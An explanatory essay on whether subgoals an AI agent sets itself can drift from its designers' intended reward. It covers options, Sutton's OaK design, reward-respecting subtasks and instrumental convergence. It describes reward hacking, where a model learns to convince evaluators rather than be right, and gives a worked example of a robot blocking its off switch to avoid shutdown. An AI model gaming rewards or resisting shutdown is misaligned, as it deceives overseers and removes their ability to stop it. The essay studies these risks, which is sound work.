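# Can the subgoals an AI agent sets itself drift away from the reward its designers intended?

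## What a subgoal is and three ways it can go wrong

A subgoal is an intermediate objective, such as reaching a doorway, picking up a key or practising a skill, that an AI agent pursues on the way to another goal. Sometimes a designer or user chooses the subgoal. In other systems the agent chooses it, and nobody has checked beforehand that reaching it helps. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, have studied subgoals for decades, mostly to make learning faster. AI safety researchers worry that an agent that sets its own subgoals might pursue them instead of the reward its designers specified, or instead of what the designers meant by that reward.

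*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) ranks robots by how much autonomy they have. At the lowest level, a system finds the best strategy for a goal that someone else has set. At the middle level, the system invents subgoals. Its final task still comes from outside, but it decides how to break that task into parts. At the highest level, open-ended learners are told to learn as much as they can, and they generate new goals from signals such as novelty or surprise. The worry about drift applies to the upper two levels.

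### A robot, a door and a parcel

Suppose a robot (the agent) has to fetch a parcel from the next room of an office. A single door joins the rooms, and a patch of freshly waxed floor lies between the robot and the door. The robot's state is its position on a grid of floor tiles, and each action is a move of one tile. Each move puts the robot in a new state and brings a reward, which is a single number. The designers have set the reward to +1 for reaching the parcel, −1 for every step on waxed floor, and 0 for every other step. The task ends when the robot reaches the parcel.

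The robot's job is to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the eighteenth step adds 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84, to the return. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A value function estimates the expected return from each state onward. Reward and value can differ sharply. The robot gets a reward of 0 for standing in the doorway, but if the parcel is six steps further on, the doorway's value is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Much of the trouble with subgoals comes from confusing reward with value.

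Now the robot decides to get to the door first. The door is its subgoal, and the behaviour it learns for getting there is an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines an option by a policy for acting, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states in which the option may start. The robot needs something to maximise while it learns the option, so it usually gets a second reward that exists only inside the agent. In the simplest recipe, this internal reward is 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else, and the waxed floor does not affect it. The robot now has two rewards to maximise, and nothing in the recipe ensures that behaviour which maximises one will also maximise the other.

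### Why agents bother with subgoals

Subgoals are useful because an agent's experience and computation are limited. An agent with unlimited time would not need them, since the best policy can always be written out in single actions, and a fixed menu of options can even exclude that policy, as Klissarov and colleagues point out. If a robot is rewarded only for the parcel and wanders at random, it may go a very long time before it receives anything to learn from, whereas heading for the door at least takes it somewhere new. When the reward does arrive, the robot has to work out which earlier decisions led to it, and this is easier with a few large decisions than with hundreds of moves. Planning also takes less computation, because a sequence of hundreds of steps may shrink to a handful of choices between options, and errors in the robot's model of the world have fewer chances to accumulate.

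Agents built on large language models have the same problem with long tasks. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) studied web tasks that reward the agent only for completing the whole task. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, got stuck partway in nearly half of their attempts. Prompting a Gemini model to plan by subgoals as it worked raised its success rate by about ten percentage points. The team also trained a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, with extra reward for reaching milestones, and its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The milestones don't account for all of that gain, since an earlier reinforcement-learning method, WebRL, had already brought an open model to 38.4%.

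A bad breakdown of the task, though, can slow learning or lock the agent into a worse solution. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where an agent choosing each small movement might have found the push and jiggle needed to open it.

The subgoals an agent invents come from four main sources. Many methods look for bottleneck states, such as standing in a doorway or holding a key, which the agent must reach before it can get to a large part of its world. Others start from state features, the properties by which the agent describes its situation. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, as saying at MIT that "each feature produces a sub problem." A third source is curiosity, an intrinsic reward, meaning one the agent gives itself.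 Most versions described in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) favour either unfamiliar states or actions that improve the agent's own predictions. Finally, a language model can write the plan. One prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) instructs a planner model to pick "a small objective that advances the overall task" and hand it to a second model that acts.

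### What the designers wrote down and what they wanted

The numbers +1, −1 and 0 are the specified reward. The intended reward is what the designers wanted those numbers to represent, and the two can differ. People in the office presumably want the parcel delivered undamaged to the right desk without anyone being knocked over, but the specified reward covers only the parcel's location and the wax. More generally, Van Lier and colleagues call the task something "of which the signal is a proxy".

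Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, cites a classification of such mismatches from earlier work. The specified reward may track the right things but give them the wrong weights, as when the penalty for scuffing the wax is so small that the robot scuffs it daily. It may use a proxy for what the designers want, such as the parcel's contact with the gripper in place of possession of the parcel. Or it may measure the right property over too narrow a range, as when it penalises scuffing the wax in the first room but not in the second.

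A terminal goal is wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is wanted only because it serves another goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant cannot tell from this choice alone whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

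The same ambiguity arises when people watch the robot. Reaching the door starts out as an instrumental goal, since the robot adopted it for the sake of the parcel. But someone who sees the robot head for the door every morning cannot tell whether it would still go there if doing so no longer helped with the parcel.

### Three faults that people call drift

#### The subgoal costs more than it brings

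The robot learns to reach the door by the shortest path, straight across the wax. Suppose this path gets it to the parcel in fourteen steps, and the fourth, fifth and sixth are on waxed tiles. A detour around the patch takes eighteen steps and has a return of 0.84. On the shortcut, the parcel's reward comes sooner and so counts for more, 0.88, but the three penalties subtract 2.88, for a return of about −2. Going through the door was a sensible subgoal, but the robot learned a bad way of reaching it because its internal reward didn't include the penalty for wax.

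Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested nearly this layout in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid had two rooms, with a field of −1 rewards before the hallway between them. They gave a planning program accurate models of the single moves and of one option for reaching the hallway. When the option took the shortest path, planning was slower than with no option. They suggest this may be because the option added computation to each update and was rarely part of a good route. An option designed to account for the task's reward along the way made planning much faster.

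In every version, the planner eventually found the best route because it compared options by the task's own reward, so the bad subgoal wasted computation but did no lasting damage. A robot that carried out the option without comparing it to others would receive the full −2. The remedy is to include the specified reward in what the option maximises, which Sutton and his co-authors call a reward-respecting subtask, and to let the agent skip options that don't improve its reward.

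#### The subgoal outlives its use

This time the robot takes the detour, but when it is halfway to the door, a colleague carries the parcel into the robot's own room, so the robot no longer needs to go through the door. Under what Klissarov and colleagues term "call-and-return", the robot follows an option until its stopping rule applies, so it will walk all the way to the door before it reconsiders. If the robot can interrupt an option, it can turn round at once. However, reconsidering at every step takes computation, and saving computation was one reason for using options.

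A language-model agent's subgoal is often just a line of text, which makes it easy to replace. The planner prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* includes the instruction "Revise the subgoal if a necessary premise fails", and each subgoal the planner writes replaces the last. This is the right kind of remedy, since it combines a stopping rule with a regular check of the subgoal against the task. Experiments are needed to show whether models follow such an instruction reliably.

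A variety of this problem is harder to fix. If the parcel lay behind the door in every training run, the robot may have learned simply to go to the door, with no separate subgoal that anyone could cancel. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this, called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learned to collect a coin from a fixed spot. After researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent needed training in which the coin moved around, not a better stopping rule.

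#### The subgoal serves the wrong reward

Finally, suppose the robot goes round the wax, forgets about the door as soon as it is through, and picks up the parcel in eighteen steps, but wedges a fire door open and pushes a visitor aside on the way. By the specified reward, the whole run and every subgoal in it are flawless. Tying the subgoals more closely to that reward would only make the robot better at earning the wrong reward. The designers have to correct the reward itself, or keep the ability to correct it once they see the result.

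Real systems do this too. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing evaluators that it was right, but didn't make it right more often. They use the term reward hacking for shortcuts that score well without achieving the intended goal.

Designers can also cause this fault by trying to help. Suppose the robot learns too slowly, so they add a reward of 0.01 for every step it spends in the doorway. With no time limit, staying there forever is worth 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99), which is 1. Going on from there to fetch the parcel is worth 0.95, so the robot stays. The designers have rewarded the doorway as though it were good in itself, when its value came from what lay beyond it. Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflation.

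A robot parked in a doorway could therefore have any of these faults, and measuring its return under the specified reward shows which one. If the return has been poor from the start, the subgoal was never worth pursuing. If the return was good until the parcel moved, the robot has kept pursuing the subgoal after it stopped being useful. If the return is as high as it can be, the fault is in the reward itself. This last case is the hardest to notice because the designers' measurements all indicate success.

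### Four views and the questions between them

Researchers disagree about which of these faults matters most, and four views stand out.

1. A fixed reward keeps invented subgoals useful. Sutton and his co-authors let the agent invent as many subtasks as it likes, provided that each keeps the original reward and adds only a limited bonus for stopping in certain states. His proposed design for a general agent, which NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* outlines, goes from feature to subtask to option, then to a model of the option's effects, and plans with that model.
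2. Subgoals stay means. A competent agent drops a subgoal that no longer serves its final goal. People who accept this still argue over whether it is good news, because some means, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, would serve almost any final goal.
3. Training turns means into ends. An objective that paid off all through training can persist in settings where it no longer does.
4. The reward already departs from what designers intend. On this view, which Marklund and his co-authors support with a mathematical example, people mix their means into the reward before the agent has invented anything.

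These views differ on three factual questions. The first is whether designers can set bonuses and penalties so that the true reward still determines what the agent does. Sutton's proposal depends on this, and conflation is a reason to doubt it. The second is whether agents drop a subgoal once it has served its purpose. The second view implies that they do, and the third that they don't. The last is whether an outside reward continues to guide agents that generate their own training goals, or whether those goals gradually replace it.

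## The view that a fixed reward keeps invented subgoals useful

Richard Sutton wants agents to invent subgoals in large numbers and without supervision. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that designers should let the agent define its subproblems entirely by itself, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report of the talk. The argument that such an agent won't drift despite this freedom is that it only proposes subgoals, while an external reward, which the subgoals don't change, determines which of them ever influence its actions.

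### The OaK design

Sutton calls his design OaK, short for options and knowledge. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) lists OaK as step eleven of a twelve-step research programme, which starts with simple prediction and ends with agents that make other agents or people more capable. Throughout the plan, a reward that arrives from the environment at every time step defines the agent's ultimate goal.

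NeurIPS's outline of OaK lists five steps that the agent repeats for as long as it runs. For the office robot from the previous section, they would go roughly like this:

1. The robot constructs new features out of ones it already has. A feature might be "standing in the doorway" or "battery more than half full".
2. It ranks its features by how much they help with learning and planning, and poses a subtask for each of the top ones: collect reward, and finish in a state where this feature is high.
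3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how much reward the option will collect and where it will end.
5. It plans with its models, which improves its value estimates and its policy for the main task.

OaK also prunes its subgoals. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues describe feedback processes that continually rate every feature, subtask, option and model. If a model never proves useful in planning, the agent eventually deletes it along with its option and subtask, and uses the space for a new feature. A pointless subgoal therefore uses some memory and computation until the agent deletes it.

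The agent can also benefit from an option without carrying it out. In the plan's basic agent, a primary policy picks every action, and learning and planning both adjust that policy towards more reward. Planning runs in the background, where the agent can use an option to imagine a long stretch of behaviour in one step. The doorway option could therefore improve the robot's route to the parcel without controlling its wheels.

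Much of this does not exist yet. The Tech reports that at MIT in May 2026, Sutton named two unsolved problems: learning continually without forgetting, and generating new features from existing ones. He said the lack of continual learning was the main reason he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show. When a neural network trains on one new experience after another, it tends to overwrite what it knew or lose its ability to learn. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton says the forgetting can be cured by giving every weight in the network its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change on any one example, and by continually adding new random units for the network to try out.

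Sutton also says in that interview that nobody in the field has yet gotten an agent to learn a model of its world and then plan with it. Javed, his former student, limits this claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because agents in Sutton's own 2022 experiments learned models and planned with them, using subgoals that the researchers had picked.

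Sutton and Javed left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Its long-term target, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on about 20 watts. The lab's first research post, on step sizes, presents NetworkIDBD, a training method that gives credit only to signals that predict something, whereas standard methods also learn from noise. That work belongs to the early steps of the Alberta Plan. The 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks is still the best source for details of how an invented subgoal would stay tied to the main reward.

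### What a reward-respecting subtask maximises

Sutton and colleagues describe every kind of subtask with one formula, the general value function. An ordinary value function adds up reward until the task ends. A general value function can add up any quantity, which they call the cumulant and write as c. It can also stop before the task does, and at that point it adds a one-off amount, the stopping value z. If the option starts in state s and stops after K steps, the total is

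v(s) = E[ c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹c(S_K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K) ]

where E means the average over everything that might happen and γ is the discount factor. Choosing c and z defines the subtask. The agent then searches for a policy and a stopping rule, which together make up an option, that give the highest total.

The usual ways of defining subgoals differ only in their choices of c and z. A shortest-path subtask gives a reward of -1 for every step and allows the option to stop only at the subgoal. An eigenoption, a type of option that Machado and others developed in earlier work, follows a signal that is computed from the connections between states and is independent of the task's reward.

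| Subtask | Cumulant, added at each step | Stopping value |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | the reward | none, since the agent may not stop early |
| Shortest path to a doorway | −1 | 0 at the doorway, −∞ anywhere else |
| Eigenoption | change in a signal based on the layout | 0 |
| Reward-respecting | the reward | estimated main-task value, plus a bonus |

With the reward as the cumulant, the robot loses a point for each waxed tile during the subtask, just as it does in the main task. The stopping value is harder to get right. If it were just the estimated value of the state, the subtask would be the same as the main task, and the robot would learn nothing new from solving it. The stopping value therefore has to favour the subtask's own feature slightly.

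To define that lean, Sutton and his co-authors assume that the agent estimates value as a weighted sum of features, w·x(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, in which xᵢ(s) says how strongly feature i is present in state s and wᵢ is how much the agent currently thinks that feature is worth. The subtask for feature i then has the stopping value

z(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The value z(s) is the ordinary estimate with the feature's current weight, wᵢ, replaced by a more optimistic one, the bonus weight w̄ᵢ, which is one of the highest values wᵢ has had over time. The stopping bonus is the difference between z(s) and the ordinary estimate, (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s).

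Suppose the robot describes each state by two features, being in the doorway and battery charge, with current weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It stands in the doorway with a half-full battery, so it estimates the state's value as 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The doorway's weight has been as high as 1, at times when parcels kept turning up next door. The stopping value is therefore 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2, which includes a bonus of 0.4. When the robot is in the middle of the room with the same charge, the doorway feature is 0, so the stopping value is the ordinary estimate of 0.2, with no bonus.

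The optimism is useful because a feature's worth changes with circumstances. The robot learns a good way to the doorway now so that the option is ready when the doorway matters again. Sutton and his co-authors add that a feature whose weight never changes isn't worth a subtask, because the agent could learn its value once. An OaK agent will therefore have many options that it shouldn't use at the moment.

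Finally, the stopping rule ends the option in any state where the stopping value is at least as high as the subtask total the agent expects from continuing. So an option can end without reaching its feature.

These rules sometimes produce behaviour that looks like drift. Suppose the parcel is six steps beyond the doorway, the bonus weight is 1, and the robot is already one tile past the door. If it steps back into the doorway and stops, it scores 1 on the subtask. If it goes on to the parcel, the reward arrives on the fifth step and counts for 0.99⁴, or 0.96, so the option sends the robot back to the doorway. Sutton and his co-authors saw the same behaviour in the two-room grid. Their learned option returned to the hallway from cells just beyond it, but went to the goal from cells nearer the goal.

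### The planner leaves the bonus out

An option that walks away from the parcel does no harm if the robot never picks it there. The robot's planner chooses by repeatedly updating its estimate V of each state's value:

V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

The options o include the single moves, which count as options that stop after one step. For each option, r(s, o) is the main-task reward that the model predicts while the option runs. The sum covers the states s′ where the option might stop, and p(s′ | s, o) is the chance of stopping in each, discounted for the time it takes to get there. The formula contains neither z nor the bonus weight. The bonus shaped the option while the agent was learning it, but after that the planner evaluates the option only by the reward it would earn on the main task.

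When the robot is one tile past the door, the planner scores going back to the doorway at 0.99 × 0.951, or 0.94, because it uses the doorway's value for fetching the parcel. It scores going forward at 0.96, so it sends the robot forward, although the doorway option on its own would have turned the robot round.

The same comparison keeps the planner off the wax. The detour from the start to the doorway takes twelve steps, so its value in the subtask is 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. The planner replaces the subtask's value of 1 at the doorway with the doorway's main-task value of 0.951, discounts it by one more step, and gets 0.99¹² × 0.951 = 0.843, exactly the value of the best route. A shortest-path option that reaches the doorway in eight steps, three of them on wax, gets −2.88 + 0.99⁸ × 0.951, or about −2.00. Sutton and his co-authors found that a bonus weight of 100 made even their reward-respecting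 option cut through the penalties, and the planner would also value that option at about −2.

These numbers follow from a general argument. Let v*(s) be the most reward that any behaviour can earn from state s. Following an option and then acting as well as possible is one such behaviour, so it cannot earn more than v*(s). At least one single move, followed by the best behaviour, earns exactly v*(s). So if the models are correct and every single move is available, the maximum in the update settles at v*(s), whatever options the agent has added. Adding many useless subgoals would slow the planner down but would not change its final values.

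This is also how the stopping bonus differs from the 0.01 per step that kept the robot standing in the doorway in the earlier example. The designers put that 0.01 into the reward itself, so it counts in r(s, o) and the planner maximises it along with the rest of the reward.

### Two gridworlds

Sutton and his co-authors ran the whole sequence on the two-room grid, which has 72 cells apart from the goal. To learn the hallway option, the agent moved in a random direction at every step and used the results to estimate what a better policy would have earned, a technique called off-policy learning. Its estimate of the option's value at the start first fell, because the near-random behaviour kept incurring the penalties, and then rose to the correct value of 0.895.

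Next the agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn models of the option and of the four moves. After about 20,000 steps, the models were good enough for near-optimal planning. Adding the option meant that each planning update compared five choices instead of four, but the speed-up from the reward-respecting option more than made up for the extra work.

A harder test used a grid of four rooms with a hallway between each neighbouring pair. The agent moved in the intended direction two times out of three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The team built four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, and compared them with four shortest-path options to the same hallways, four eigenoptions, and options from option-critic, a method that sets no subtasks and adjusts its options directly to earn more main-task reward. The team then ran the same planner with each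 set.

Planning went fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and option-critic's. Planning with single moves alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, but it kept improving and finished slightly ahead of all the others. Sutton and his co-authors doubt that this lead means much, because the plots show the planner's own estimate of the start value, and for many of the methods that estimate ended above the highest possible return. Even if the lead isn't real, the benefit of good subgoals here was faster planning.

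Option-critic came last, even though it too works only from the main-task reward. Its agent reached the goal reliably, but it learned only from places its own behaviour took it to, and in much of the grid its options looked random. Option-critic also gave its options no distinct stopping values, so it rarely produced four different, useful ones. Keeping the main reward does not by itself produce good subgoals, and it is the bonus that makes the options differ from one another.

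The experiments did not test how an agent invents subgoals, which is the step that matters most here. The researchers chose the hallways themselves because they are obvious bottlenecks. An OaK agent would have to find its own features, which Sutton counts among the unsolved parts. His team's results are good evidence about how to pursue a given subgoal, but very little evidence about what an agent would do with ten thousand of its own.

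### Where the argument could fail

The guarantee that bad options change nothing depends on correct models. Sutton and his co-authors assume that an agent's option models will normally be accurate and stable while its value estimates are still changing. They give the example of chess, where the rules are known exactly, but they write that no model can be complete because the world is far larger than the agent.

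If the robot learned its shortcut before anyone waxed the floor, its model predicts no penalties. The planner scores the shortcut at 0.88 and the detour at 0.84, so the robot takes the shortcut and gets 2.88 less reward than predicted. If it then corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error, the shortcut's score drops to 0.59, and the next morning it takes the detour. Continual learning keeps the loss small, at one bad crossing. But the main reward corrects mistakes only after the agent has suffered the consequences, which would be too late if the shortcut led over an open lift shaft.

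Errors in value estimates can cause the same problem. Suppose a colleague carries the parcel into the robot's room while the robot still values the doorway at 0.95. The planner will keep sending the robot to the doorway because its estimate of the main-task reward is out of date, not because of the stopping bonus. An observer would mistake this for a subgoal that had outlived its use. Once the robot has noticed where the parcel is, more planning corrects the estimate.

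Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. Suppose two options are each worth 0.8, and the planner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is 0.9 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.85. With five such options, the highest estimate averages about 0.89. Sutton and his co-authors attribute the impossible values in the four-room grid to this effect, called maximisation bias. It matters more for an agent that keeps adding subgoals, because each new option is another value that may be overestimated and chosen as the maximum. Pruning may not catch such an option, since OaK removes only models that never help in planning, and a model that gets its option chosen through an overestimate appears helpful until experience corrects it.

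The agent also has to be able to interrupt an option, or it will keep walking to the door after the parcel has moved. When Sutton and his colleagues checked their planning results against actual returns, their agent chose the best option again in every state and took only one action from it, so their results describe an agent that can switch options at every step. The Alberta Plan's primary policy also chooses again at every time step. But Sutton and his colleagues expect planning to be slow compared with acting, so the policy may for a while keep making choices that the planner has not yet revised.

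The experiments also left out the reward lost during learning. The agent collected −1 rewards throughout its 50,000 random steps, but they measured only how fast it could plan afterwards. One principle of the Alberta Plan is that all times are alike, with no training period in which rewards matter less. Instead of practising first, an agent could learn its options while it does its job, since off-policy learning lets it study one behaviour while following another. Option-critic shows, however, that an agent relying on ordinary experience alone learns well only where its job takes it. A robot that never leaves the good route won't know much about the alternatives, but it would lose reward on every waxed tile if it explored them.

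Some researchers object to OaK's structure. Robin Chauhan, who hosts the podcast TalkRL, recorded several of them just after Sutton presented OaK at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned against building structure into agents and then proposed so much of it. Beck and Alex Goldie argued that a large enough network, trained on enough tasks, would learn to plan and to form skills without being told how. They may be right about capability, but the built-in structure is what makes OaK attractive as a way to address drift, because one can point to the line of the algorithm where the bonus is removed. If planning emerges inside a trained network instead, researchers would have no such line to point to and would have to test from outside whether the network's subgoals serve the main reward.

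All the evidence so far concerns planning speed in small grids. Sutton and his co-authors make no claim about safety or alignment, and they take the main-task reward as given, so their method cannot correct a wrong reward.

### What Sutton has said about agents' goals

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton calls having a goal the essence of intelligence and borrows John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computation that contributes to achieving goals. He says the reward function "is arbitrary". For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. OaK is a theory of how to pursue a reward, and it would work the same way for a good reward or a terrible one. Sutton has written about choosing rewards in an essay with David Silver on what they call the era of experience.

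Patel asked how an AI could work towards a goal like a successful startup, where the reward may take ten years to arrive. Sutton used chess as an example. A player who takes a piece predicts a better chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the move. The player learns from the capture without treating captures as the goal of the game. If the capture turns out to be a trap, the prediction falls again and the later loss corrects what the player learned. Reward-respecting subtasks rest on the same idea, that intermediate steps matter because of what they predict.

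Sutton does not present any of this as a way to keep AI under human control. When Patel suggested giving AIs robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there are universal values everyone could agree on. He liked the idea of teaching general principles and thought that change should be voluntary, not imposed. He also thinks it inevitable that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time, and he encourages people to think positively about it. The one worry he raised about an AI's goals changing was that an AI copying in knowledge from another digital mind might also take in viruses or "hidden goals". In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says his biggest ambition is a mind that stays coherent and doesn't drift "off into crazy land", but there he is talking about keeping an agent's knowledge correct.

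One of Sutton's ideas complicates the picture of a single reward from outside the agent. He told Patel that part of the reward should be for coming to understand the environment better. He went further in a July 2026 group interview, which 金 (2026) wrote up for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. Babies, he said, track how much they are still learning from a toy and move on when it bores them. He thinks an agent that could measure its own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward would be a transformative design.

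If the planner also maximises that internal reward, it no longer filters the reward out as it does a stopping bonus. Suppose the robot receives 0.01 for every step on which it is still learning something, and the doorway offers something new to learn for a hundred steps. Staying for those hundred steps and then fetching the parcel is worth 0.98, against 0.95 for going straight on, so the robot stays and the parcel arrives a hundred steps late. If the doorway kept supplying something new to learn, the robot would never leave.

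## The view that subgoals stay means, and the dispute over whether that makes them safe

Sutton relies on a particular algorithm to keep subgoals subordinate. Other researchers rely on competence alone, and expect any agent that reasons well about means and ends to drop a subgoal once it stops helping. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats this as obvious, remarking in an aside in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligent agent will "of course routinely want to change its subgoals" as it learns more.

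Suppose the robot is halfway to the door when a colleague carries the parcel back into its room. The parcel is now four steps away, and the door is six steps ahead. Turning round at once is worth 0.99³, or 0.97. Walking to the door first and then ten steps back to the parcel is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. A robot that knows where the parcel is and can do this calculation will turn round. On this view, keeping a subgoal after it stops being useful is a mistake in reasoning, and better reasoning removes it.

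People who agree that subgoals stay means to an end have drawn opposite conclusions about their safety. Some think subgoals are therefore a safer kind of goal, safe enough to build an AI around. Others expect the worst behaviour of advanced AI to come from subgoals that serve exactly the goal they were set for.

### A cake and a restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that an instrumental goal carries limits that a terminal goal lacks. Their example is a baker whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal, and the baker has to do that without making the other steps towards the cake much harder, as melting the oven or smashing the eggs in the rush to the supermarket would.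 The office robot keeps off the wax for the same reason. Sutton and his co-authors had to write that limit into the subtask, whereas Wentworth and Lorell expect it to follow from what a subgoal is.

Making a cake comes with more limits when the cake is itself a subgoal. A chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success gets an order for a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to spare any ingredient or tool that might be useful for another dish. Other chefs share the kitchen, so the chef should put leftover eggs back where the others will look for them. The chef therefore has reasons to be predictable and to let others see what is going on. Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds a lot like corrigibility, the term in AI safety for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't work against them.

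Almost every job in a restaurant kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef whose terminal goal is to bake one cake might grab all three at the start. But a chef who bakes it for the restaurant's sake leaves them for whoever needs them most, and may even clean a counter for a colleague.

In the argument so far, the chef is considerate only towards colleagues and might be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if nearly all goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoids interfering with those resources will mostly avoid interfering with anyone, whatever its own final goal is. They then question whether an AI needs a final goal at all, and propose one whose top-level goals are of the same kind as its subgoals, with the same built-in limits.

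The proposal is at an early stage. To develop the theory, they would take a class of optimisation problems, split each problem into subproblems and write out the limits that each subproblem inherits. They also suggest an experiment in which researchers train a system to work with many copies of itself on shared goals.

### Who counts as a fellow chef

One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out that agents who know they share an end, like the chefs who work for the same restaurant, will coordinate anyway. The commenter predicted that an AI built only from widely useful subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked why such an AI would let a human spend money it held. The reply was that the AI would build robots on that scale only if doing so didn't interfere with the subgoals behind a wide variety of other ends, and that it would leave the robots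 available for others to use.

This protects people only as far as they need what nearly every other agent needs. Another commenter observed that a chef's limits do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Breathable air is essential to people but of little use to most machines. A third commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others saw nobody to disturb, but the commenter was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons. Whether the music gets in anyone's way depends on whose goals count, and the theory of subgoals doesn't settle that. The commenter who brought up cockroaches still saw some promise in the idea, because designers might only have to aim for a broad region of possible goals instead of hitting one almost exactly.

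The first commenter also doubted that the limits would work, since constraints tend to be either too restrictive or too easy to get around. A strict rule against irreversible actions would stop a cook from breaking an egg, while a looser rule leaves gaps that a clever agent could exploit. A corrigible agent can avoid this problem by asking the person it works for whenever an action looks unusual, but an agent with no final goal may have no such person to ask.

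The discussion produced a better version of the limits, in which the agent applies a penalty for everything it uses. If one more egg would improve the cake by 1 but tomorrow's omelettes by 2, the chef leaves the egg. Penalties are more flexible than rules, so they allow a head chef to close the kitchen for a renovation that stops everybody's work for a month but is worthwhile in the long run. They are hard to set for harms that depend on how people will react, such as damage to a reputation.

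Conflict is a more serious problem for this argument. A chef has no reason to leave counter space for someone who is trying to burn down the restaurant, and one commenter argued that the whole argument fails in policing and war, where agents gain by disrupting each other's plans. Another wrote that it also fails once an agent is so powerful that nobody can stop it. The chef looks after the other chefs because the restaurant would suffer without them, and an AI that could do without people would lose that reason to look after them.

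Removing the final goal creates a new problem, because the subgoals then have no value. If every goal serves another and the list is finite, the chain must run in a circle, as when A serves B and B serves A. Suppose each is one step from the other and neither brings any reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, A is worth 0.99 times as much as B, and B 0.99 times as much as A, which is possible only if both are worth nothing. So something in the circle must be worth having for itself. The obvious candidate is keeping out of the way of other agents' subgoals, but that would then be a final goal, and designers would have to specify it correctly like any other.

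### Harm without drift

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates these tendencies with a robot that exists only to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources such as energy and matter, so that it can play more chess.

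Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with very different aims do it because failing to would interfere with those aims.

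The office robot can do harm in the same unemotional way. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch it off permanently before it reaches the parcel. The risk lowers the value of the best route from 0.84 to 0.76. If the robot first spends two steps blocking the switch, it is certain to get the parcel, but two steps later. That is worth 0.99¹⁹, or 0.83, so it blocks the switch. If the risk were below about 2%, the delay would lower the value more than the risk does, and the robot would leave the switch alone. Once it has the parcel, it has no further reason to block the switch. Blocking is therefore always a means, and the robot drops it exactly when a competent agent should. The harm comes from a reward that counts parcels and wax but leaves out people's ability to stop the robot.

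Wentworth and Lorell could accept all of this. They too expect a chef whose terminal goal is one cake to seize the counter space. Unlike Omohundro and Bostrom, they hope designers can build a capable agent without a terminal goal of this kind.

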